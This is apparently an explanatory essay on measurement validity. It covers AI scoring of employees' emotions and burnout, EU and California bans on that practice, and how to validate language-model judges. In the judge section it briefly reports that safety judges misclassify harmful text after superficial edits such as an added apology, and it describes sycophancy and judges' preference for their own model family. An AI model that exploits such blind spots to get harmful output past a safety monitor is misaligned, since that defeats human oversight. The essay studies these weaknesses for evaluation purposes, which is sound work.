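Information about who the writer is could also affect a model's score. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) asked language models to answer mental health questionnaires as invented patients with different races, gender identities, incomes and relationships. These demographic details accounted for 70.3 percent of the variation in average scores between groups, compared with 1.5 percent for the choice of model. Because the patients were simulated, the study doesn't show that models score real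 people by demographic expectations. An employer could test for this by scoring the same messages under different names or job titles.

For many other groups the evidence is thinner. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) cites research in which language models' ability to detect depression from speech varied with age, gender and language. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues that emotional expression also varies with neurological differences. This is plausible, since an autistic employee may speak in a flat tone or avoid eye contact without being unhappy, but the argument doesn't measure how much any score is off. Scores also need the same tests across dialects and for people with disabilities.

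### When people know about the score

People can react to being scored. The measurement equation also applies to this case if we treat the same employees, before and after they learn about the burnout score, as the two groups.

Suppose burnout has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. At first the score equals burnout plus an error with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the two correlate at 0.80. Employees then learn that their manager sees the scores, and they start softening their messages. The more burned out they are, the more they have to hide, so the score's loading on burnout falls from 1 to 0.6. The average score drops from 5 to 3 with no change in burnout, and the correlation falls to 0.62. If some people hide their burnout better than others, that adds error, and the correlation could fall to about 0.55.

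People certainly have the skills to do this. EPIC points out that people often look calm or amused when they are angry or stressed, to soothe a situation or avoid conflict. The students who pretended to engage in Fuller and colleagues' study usually fooled the observers. But that study did not compare students who were being scored with students who were not, so it cannot show how much scoring increases pretending. The effect of AI scores on employees' words and facial expressions is still largely inferred.

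An employer could test whether telling employees about a score changes its meaning by randomly choosing when each team learns about it. All employees would complete a confidential questionnaire that managers could not see. If informed teams had lower scores than uninformed teams with the same questionnaire results, the announcement would have changed the score's meaning. Volunteers in a validation study have little reason to hide anything, so a correlation from that study may overstate how well the score works once managers use it.

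Managers can also distort a score. Donald Campbell warned that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it. If a manager's bonus depends on the department's average burnout score, the manager could hire another person, which may reduce burnout and therefore the score. The manager could also ban emails after 7 p.m. Because late messages are one of the score's indicators, the ban may lower the score even if employees still do the same work at night and send it in the morning.

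The employer can't distinguish these cases from the score alone. It would need a second measure that nobody's bonus depends on, and would have to keep collecting it after the score came into use.

### When the model changes

Unlike a paper questionnaire, a scoring system that runs on a vendor's language model can change suddenly if the vendor updates the model, the prompt or the rule that turns ratings into a number. Lin's results suggest that an update could change who gets flagged even if the number of flags stays the same, although successive versions of one model may be more alike than the different models Lin compared. There is less direct evidence on how updates change the scores of systems already in use.

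Test publishers link each new edition to the old one, and the same method would work here. Before switching, the vendor could score the same 500 employees' messages with both versions. If the old version gave an average of 5.0 and the new one 5.6, the extra 0.6 would come from the update. Subtracting 0.6 from the new scores would keep the averages comparable, provided the two versions ranked people in nearly the same order and differed by similar amounts in every group. Otherwise, the updated version would be a new instrument and would need new validation. For this check, the vendor would have to tell its customers about updates and keep the old version available.

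### What the European ban covers

Lawmakers in the European Union and California have banned some emotion scoring at work. The prohibitions in the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. One bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

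The Act's *Recital 44*, an introductory passage that explains the ban, first describes "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, since emotional expression varies across cultures, situations and even within one person. It then lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability, which closely resemble Barrett and colleagues' criteria for facial expressions. After these scientific grounds, the recital mentions discrimination, intrusiveness and the imbalance of power at work and in education.

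Non-binding guidelines from the European Commission limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes faces, voices, gestures, heartbeats and the way a person types, but not the content of written text. The burnout score uses chat and email, so it seems to fall outside the ban. Adding typing rhythm or video calls could bring it under the ban.

The guidelines give examples on each side of the line:

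| Banned | Not banned under this rule |
|---|---|
| A call center tracks its employees' anger by webcam or voice | The call center tracks its customers' anger by voice |
| Software infers the mood of a team from its video calls | A broadcaster counts how often its presenters smile |
| A school infers students' interest and attention | A school tracks students' eyes to detect cheating in an exam |
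| An employer uses emotion recognition in hiring | Software detects a driver's fatigue to prevent accidents |

The second banned example matters for employers who want only an average, because software that calculates a team's mood from video calls still infers the emotions of people on those calls. A vendor also cannot avoid the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude".

Other cases are less clear. Fatigue counts as a physical state and not an emotion, but exhaustion is a component of burnout. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the rules do not distinguish mood from emotion, or settle whether they cover a meeting transcription tool that detects emotions as a secondary function. The medical exception covers certified medical devices used for therapy, but not general monitoring of stress or burnout. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's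 turnover, and Future of Privacy Forum notes that authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025.

### What California's law covers

California's governor signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), bans employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognize, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data. Neural data comes from measuring nervous system activity, for example with an EEG headset.

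California's law covers more than biometric data, although ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes it as a ban on using biometric data to predict emotions. The law defines a surveillance tool as one that collects employees' data, activities, communications, biometrics or behavior by means other than direct observation by a person. A model that infers emotions from employees' emails therefore appears to fall under California's law but not the EU's ban. California's law does not define "emotional state", so a vendor could still argue that burnout is a work condition rather than an emotion.

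The law allows surveillance tools that ensure safety. A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier version as targeting "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable practices". That version allowed safety tools only if they did not use AI to infer emotions. The final text dropped this condition, so a hospital might now argue that monitoring nurses' distress protects patients. The law also has an exemption for aircraft development and for defense, security, military and space products, but only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or contract.

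The penalty is up to $500 per violation, and a court can also award punitive damages and order an employer to stop the violation. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. Amendments removed employees' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, since California laws generally start on the January 1 after enactment unless they specify another date, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

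### Which objections could better evidence answer?

A vendor could answer some of the scientific objections with data on how often the score gives false alarms, whether it distinguishes anger from concentration, and whether people in the same state get the same score in every group. Evidence of this last property, invariance, would also answer the claim that the score discriminates through measurement error, but not every concern about what employers do with accurate scores. Neither ban exempts scores that pass these tests.

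The scope of the European ban is hard to explain by the science alone. A scowl is no better a sign of anger in a shop than in an office, yet the ban covers only employees and students. The evidence is also weak for text, as Rai and colleagues' results show. *In the name of security (against science)* (Caso, 2025) criticizes the Act for admitting serious scientific doubts about emotion recognition but prohibiting it only in very limited cases. The limits make more sense as a response to power, because a customer who dislikes a shop's cameras can often go elsewhere, while an employee who objects to the company's software may have to find another job.

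Better accuracy does not answer the privacy objection and can strengthen it. An employee may want to keep a depressive episode from a manager, and a perfect depression score would reveal it. In the Budapest Bank case of 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ordered a bank to stop analyzing emotions in recorded calls. As Future of Privacy Forum describes the decision, the authority stressed that employees are vulnerable because of their subordinate position. They would be subordinate even if the software never made a mistake. The objection holds whether or not consequences count as part of validity, because a score can measure its construct perfectly and still give an employer information it should not have.

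### The case for permitted uses

Some uses avoid these objections because the person being scored controls the result. In Business Reporter, Michel Valstar, the chief executive of the emotion-software company BlueSkeye, warned that a broad ban could prevent low-risk uses such as training doctors to be more empathetic. The European Commission's guidelines allow emotion recognition for personal training if the results do not reach human resources staff or affect the person's job. A doctor practicing a difficult conversation has little reason to fool the software. Observer labels are also appropriate in this case because the construct is how the doctor comes across to patients.

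Medical use has a different justification. A patient who chooses to use a depression score in therapy may benefit from it, and the clinician can ask the patient about the result before acting on it. The patient may also be more honest than an employee whose manager will see the score. The score still has to be valid for that patient's group, which certification as a medical device does not by itself show.

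The safety argument for scoring a person's state is strongest when the state is closely linked to an immediate danger. A drowsy truck driver can kill someone within seconds, and developers can test a drowsiness alarm against lane departures or slow reactions in a simulator. A fairly high rate of false alarms may be acceptable if the alarm only makes a sound in the cab to prompt the driver to take a break. If it also sent a record to the employer, drivers would have a reason to cover the camera.

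## Do the same tests apply when a model judges another model?

The language model that returned "burnout 7 out of 10" was rating a person. Developers also use language models to rate the answers of other language models, because human raters cost more and work more slowly. A language model in either role is called a judge model, or judge. Developers use judges to compare chatbots and block dangerous conversations, and judges' ratings increasingly determine which answers a new model learns to give.

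Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe the usual procedure. The judge receives an item, such as one answer or a pair of answers, along with a criterion, such as "Is this reply honest?", and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, a label or a ranking, sometimes with an explanation.

When a model judges another model, the criterion it scores, such as honesty, is a construct, just as burnout is. If a chatbot gives a user the wrong date for a tax deadline, the text alone doesn't show whether the chatbot was dishonest or mistaken. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is also hard to establish from a single reply. If a user praises their own business plan and the chatbot agrees, the reply is sycophantic only if the chatbot would have said something different to a user who doubted the same plan. Helpfulness can mean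 that the answer satisfied the user or that it solved the user's problem, and a pleasant but wrong answer is helpful only in the first sense.

### Four assumptions behind judge models

Chehbouni and colleagues found that researchers usually justify using models as judges by assuming that the models can stand in for human raters, evaluate competently, work at large scale and save money.

The main evidence for the first assumption is convergent validity, measured as correlation with human ratings. These ratings can be a poor standard. For SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, annotators scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at once. Later tests of judges against these ratings used scales from 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, and showed the judges one or two summaries at a time. One study gave its judge no definition of fluency. Even a high correlation would not show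 which version of fluency the judge had measured.

There is also evidence against the second assumption. Judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions, and they confuse fluency with relevance, which is a failure of discriminant validity. Safety judges can classify an unsafe text as harmless after a superficial change such as an added apology, and in one study small changes led a judge to misclassify up to 100 percent of harmful outputs. A judge's explanation may sound convincing in such cases, but researchers have rarely tested whether these explanations reflect how the model reached its verdict.

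Model judges tend to give higher scores to answers from their own model family. This bias grows when the model being judged was trained on data generated by a model closely related to the judge, a problem known as preference leakage.

Model judges usually cost less than human raters, but Chehbouni and colleagues also count energy use and annotators' lost income against the judges' validity. This goes further than Messick, who counts harm against validity only if it results from a flaw in the measurement, since even an accurate judge can put annotators out of work.

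### Judge invariance and judge sensitivity

Most tests of judges ask whether the verdict stays the same when it should. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, add the opposite test, whether the verdict changes when it should. They define two probabilities:

- Judge invariance (S) is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the construct unchanged.
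- Judge sensitivity (R) is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that changes the construct.

A judge that calls every answer "acceptable" never changes its verdict, so it has an S of 1 and an R of 0. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. A judge that tosses a coin each time has 0.5 on both. All three are useless because their verdicts change equally often whether or not the construct has changed. This happens whenever R equals 1 − S, or equivalently when the two average 0.5, so readers need both numbers to detect it.

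Chen and colleagues applied the test to overclaiming, which is making a scientific claim that goes further than its evidence. In the claim "The drug may reduce pain in patients over 60," a scope edit might replace "patients over 60" with "adults" to cover more cases, and a strength edit might replace "may reduce" with "reduces" to make the claim more certain. Other edits, meant to leave the construct unchanged, altered features such as formatting, word order and formality.

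Three people judged whether each edit changed the construct, so that the study would not test models only against each other. They compared the two versions of each claim without knowing which one had been edited or what the edit was meant to do. They labeled 478 pairs, and any two of them agreed about 85 percent of the time. After filtering, 246 pairs with a changed construct and 96 with an unchanged one remained. The models that wrote, checked and judged the edits came from separate families.

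The researchers tested seven judges across four domains. Each judge graded the claims on a scale, and the researchers used a cutoff to turn the grades into verdicts. Moving the cutoff can raise S and lower R, or the reverse, so they compared the judges at cutoffs where S was at least 0.90.

| Judge | S | R | R for scope edits | R for strength edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
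| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the verdict changed after 5.5 percent of the harmless edits and 31.9 percent of the meaningful ones. If the two kinds of edit were equally common, about 85 percent of changed verdicts would follow a meaningful edit, so a changed verdict would be good evidence that the claim had changed. But about 42 percent of unchanged verdicts would follow a meaningful edit too. So a developer who gets the same verdict for two versions of an answer learns little about whether the new version overclaims more.

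Repeatability was a poor guide to R. When the judges graded the same material again, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R but the lowest agreement with its own earlier grades (0.41). Llama 4 Scout's agreement was almost perfect (0.97), but its verdict changed in response to fewer than one in ten meaningful edits.

All seven judges were more sensitive to wider scope than to stronger commitment, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003. Verdicts changed after 44.5 percent of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as replacing "some" with "all", but after 21.0 percent of edits that removed a hedge such as "may". Scope and strength may not be the best way to group the edits. Removing a condition, which counted as a strength edit, changed the verdict more often than two of the four kinds of scope edit. Another grouping, which the researchers tried afterwards, explained 50 percent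 of the differences between edits, compared with 40 percent for scope and strength.

The paper's summary also states that asking a model to be accurate affects the two kinds of overclaiming in opposite directions, but its main text lists this as a prediction not yet measured.

The true R may be higher than these figures, because a judge's grade can move in the right direction without crossing the cutoff. The true S may be lower, because the researchers dropped the two kinds of edit that added length, and length is one of the best-known influences on judges' verdicts. They dropped these edits because the annotators disagreed about whether adding words left a claim unchanged.

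The results also cover only one construct, and none of the seven judges was among the strongest models available. Researchers could test judges of honesty or sycophancy in the same way, but they would first need small edits that people agree raise or lower an answer's honesty or sycophancy.

### Labels that surface features can predict

Developers often validate a judge by measuring its agreement with a public set of labeled answers. Chen and colleagues tested how much of this agreement a program could achieve without assessing the content. They trained simple predictors to pick the preferred answer from each pair using surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

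| Public label set | Surface features matched the label |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (votes by people) | 67.4% |

According to the paper's summary, this range covers five sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers rather than of pairs. Surface features predicted those ratings only slightly better than chance.

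Removing one clue to the preferred answer can create another. RewardBench limited the length of preferred answers so that a model could not score well by favoring long ones. In the published set, choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7 percent of the time.

These results weaken agreement as evidence of validity. A judge that matches 70 percent of MT-Bench's labels is 20 points above chance but less than 3 points above a predictor that ignores the content. The judge may still have assessed the content, since different methods can reach similar scores, but its agreement rate can't show whether it did. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement alongside that of the best surface predictor and human raters. If surface features already match the labels about as well as people do, even high agreement is not evidence that the judge measures the construct.

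The labels can be predictable for legitimate reasons. People may prefer longer answers because they contain more useful information, just as "thanks" is a real sign of gratitude. Chen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the cause is this or a flaw in the labels. The danger is clearer when a label records how an answer was produced. In one such dataset, which some of the same researchers had built, surface features matched 99.6 percent of the labels. A model could predict the label from these features without measuring the construct, as it could from the interviewer's questions in the depression datasets.

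### An error that affected one system more than another

A judge that errs more often on one system than on the other can reverse the conclusion of a comparison. Rodrigues (2026) describes such a case from their own research in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*.

Rodrigues had teams of three AI agents plan a trip and gave the booking agent in each team the wrong destination. In some teams the agents exchanged no messages, while in others each agent broadcast its full output to the other two. A judge compared each output with six facts and counted any contradiction as a hallucination. The average share of contradicted facts was 0.289 without messages and 0.554 with broadcasting. Rodrigues concluded that broadcasting spread the booking agent's error to its teammates.

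A planner that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has noticed the error without adopting it. The judge still flagged such sentences because they contained the wrong destination. Rodrigues then had three judges from different companies rescore the saved outputs. These judges distinguished wrong values that an agent stated as its own from those it attributed to another source.

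| Score | No messages | Broadcasting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge, any contradiction | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| New judges, any mention of a wrong value | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| New judges, wrong value attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| New judges, wrong value stated as the agent's own | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The last difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For 49 of the 50 outputs that teammates wrote after broadcasting, most of the new judges found that the output attributed the wrong destination to another source. In the remaining output, they found only the right destination.

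The design explains the size of the false increase. The wrong destination affected two of the six facts (the city and the airport), and the booking agent's teammates wrote five of every eight scored outputs. If all their outputs mentioned both wrong values, the score would rise by 2/6 × 5/8 = 0.208. Mentions that teammates attributed to another source raised the score by 0.204, nearly the maximum, although none of these teammates had adopted the error.

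In Chen and colleagues' terms, this was a failure of judge invariance, because quoting an error doesn't make an agent's own claims less accurate. The comparison could still have been fair if the failure had been equally common in both kinds of team, but only agents that saw their teammates' outputs could quote them. A developer relying on this score would have favored agents that hid disagreements or never communicated.

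The corrected result is less certain than the flaw in the original score. It comes from ten teams that used broadcasting, and no person has yet checked the new labels. In later trials with 40 teams in each condition, broadcasting lowered the rate at which agents stated wrong values as their own by 0.051 when two judges had to agree, but raised it by 0.016 when either judge's label was enough. Among agents based on Meta's Llama model, 2 of 40 teammate outputs adopted the wrong destination.

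The first version of the paper (June 2026) reported, based on earlier runs, that broadcasting spread errors. The current version withdraws that claim. Nobody can rescore the earlier runs because the agents' outputs were not saved.

### A reliability statistic that barely involves the judge

Researchers have also begun to evaluate judges with reliability statistics from psychometrics. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that such a statistic can provide almost no information about the judge. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers, each against a list of ten points it should contain, and could use the verdicts on 180 of the answers. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdict on every point.

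The first statistic, KR-20, measures the internal consistency of yes-or-no items. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a judge that made no errors would have appeared no more reliable. For items of similar difficulty, KR-20 depends mainly on the number of items, K, and the average correlation between them, r:

KR-20 ≈ K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

With ten items and an average correlation of 0.098, KR-20 is 0.52. The correlation is low because an answer that contains one point often lacks another. In simulations with the judge's actual error rate of 4.7 percent, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were similar in quality to 0.68 when their quality varied widely.

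The two other statistics don't measure how often the judge makes the right pass-or-fail decision, although they appear to. When they were applied to the correct verdicts, whose accuracy is 1 by definition, one gave values from 0.54 to 0.68 and the other from 0.75 to 0.85. The second treats the ten points as a sample from a longer list and estimates whether an answer would still pass if it were checked against different points, which an examiner might want to know.

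Zhu tested only one judge, but the argument doesn't depend on which one. To isolate a judge's contribution, researchers need correct labels, or else more than one prompt or judge. Lin's depression study could do this because it varied both models and prompts. Zhu had correct labels, and so could report that the judge accepted 10.4 percent of the missing points and rejected only 0.1 percent of those present. From these rates, a teacher would know that the judge is too generous, which KR-20 would not have shown.

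### Judging research ideas

Some constructs have no correct labels, and even experts disagree about them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 model-written proposals. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model is right if it prefers the same proposal as the researcher whose scores supplied the label.

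The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the label 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Every other model was within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5's result also depended on how much it reasoned before answering, rising from 48 percent at its low-effort setting to 60 percent at its maximum.

The human figure of 77 percent applies to pairs that seemed clear to at least one expert, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53 percent of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68 percent for preferences in which the researcher was strongly confident.

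Errors in the labels probably explain little of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers. Two equally accurate researchers who make independent errors will agree 77 percent of the time if each is right about 87 percent of the time. A perfect judge would then match 87 percent of the labels, and a judge that matches 60 percent would be right about 64 percent of the time. Sampling error matters more, because with 92 pairs, 60 percent is only about two standard errors above chance. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests because many pairs share proposals with other pairs.

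The models also failed tests of judge invariance. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

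The labels record which projects researchers prefer, not which would succeed. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a reader of the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. A model that disagreed with them could sometimes be right. Checking this would require carrying out both projects in a pair and comparing the results.

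### Human questionnaires given to models

Researchers can also ask a model about itself. They give it questionnaire items written for people, such as "I get stressed out easily", and add up its answers as they would a person's. In *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), Zhicheng Lin warned that many findings from such tests may be statistical artifacts. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* argues that these questionnaires were validated with evidence from people, so researchers cannot assume that the same answers mean the same thing when a model gives them.

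Suppose researchers give a model ten anxiety items under 100 different prompts, and some prompts make it more likely to agree with any statement. Its answers to the ten items will rise and fall together across prompts, so the questionnaire will appear reliable even if nothing in the model corresponds to anxiety. To detect this, researchers can include reversed items such as "I am relaxed most of the time". If the model agrees with both kinds of item, its answers reflect a tendency to agree, which is method variance.

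A model may also have no single score. The models in Xu and Hu's study answered differently in Chinese and English, so a questionnaire given only in English would have described only their behavior in English.

Evidence on whether these scores predict behavior is mixed. Greg Serapio-García and colleagues found that some larger models gave reliable answers to personality questionnaires under particular prompts. The scores also matched the personality that software inferred from social media posts the models wrote. But the prompts for both tasks contained the same personality description, which could have produced the agreement. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Pengrui Han and colleagues found that models' answers did not reliably predict their behavior in separate tasks. Assigning a model a personality changed its answers as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on what it did.

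A model's choices may be more informative than its descriptions of itself. In 2025, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues inferred models' priorities from their choices in dilemmas and found that these priorities were related to risky behavior, including on a separate test. But other researchers found that most models' choices did not fit a unified set of preferences. A third group found that models gave less weight to protective values, such as avoiding harm, when they wrote a reply instead of choosing from a list. A multiple-choice test could therefore make a model look more cautious than it is in conversation.

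### What researchers can do with a model but not a person

Researchers can rerun a model from the same starting point and change one detail. To test a chatbot for sycophancy, they could submit the same business plan hundreds of times, with the user praising it half the time and doubting it the other half. If the chatbot's assessment follows the user's opinion, they have shown sycophancy without relying on any single reply. They can't do this with a person, who remembers the first conversation and may have changed by the second.

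Researchers can also create known cases by instructing a model to show the behavior they want to detect. Rodrigues's new score passed such a check, rising by 0.12 when agents had been given false information. Nearly all of the rise came from the booking agent, which had been instructed to repeat the wrong details. The check therefore showed that the score rises when an agent states errors it was told to state, but not that it would rise when a teammate quietly adopts one. Similarly, sycophancy that a model learned in training may look different from sycophancy it shows on instruction.

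Models have no accepted equivalent of human self-report. People can be wrong about their feelings, but their reports are still accepted as evidence of them. If a chatbot generates the statement "I answered honestly," researchers don't know whether that statement depends on how the chatbot produced its answer or on how people in its training data describe themselves. Researchers can compare its statements with its behavior across many edited conversations, but this doesn't establish whether the model has any inner state to report.

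Judges and the models they rate also learn from much of the same text, so they can make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 90 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, any two will agree 82 percent of the time, and a majority vote will be right 97 percent of the time. If they all make the same errors, they will always agree, but the vote will be right only 90 percent of the time. High agreement can therefore be a sign that adding judges has not improved accuracy. If the judged model makes the same error, all three judges may mark its wrong answer as correct.

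Using judges from different companies can reduce this problem, but their training data still overlap. As with criterion contamination in depression scores, shared errors can go unnoticed when all the evidence has the same origin. Developers therefore need some answers they can check without a model, such as calculations with known results or claims that experts have compared with the original documents.
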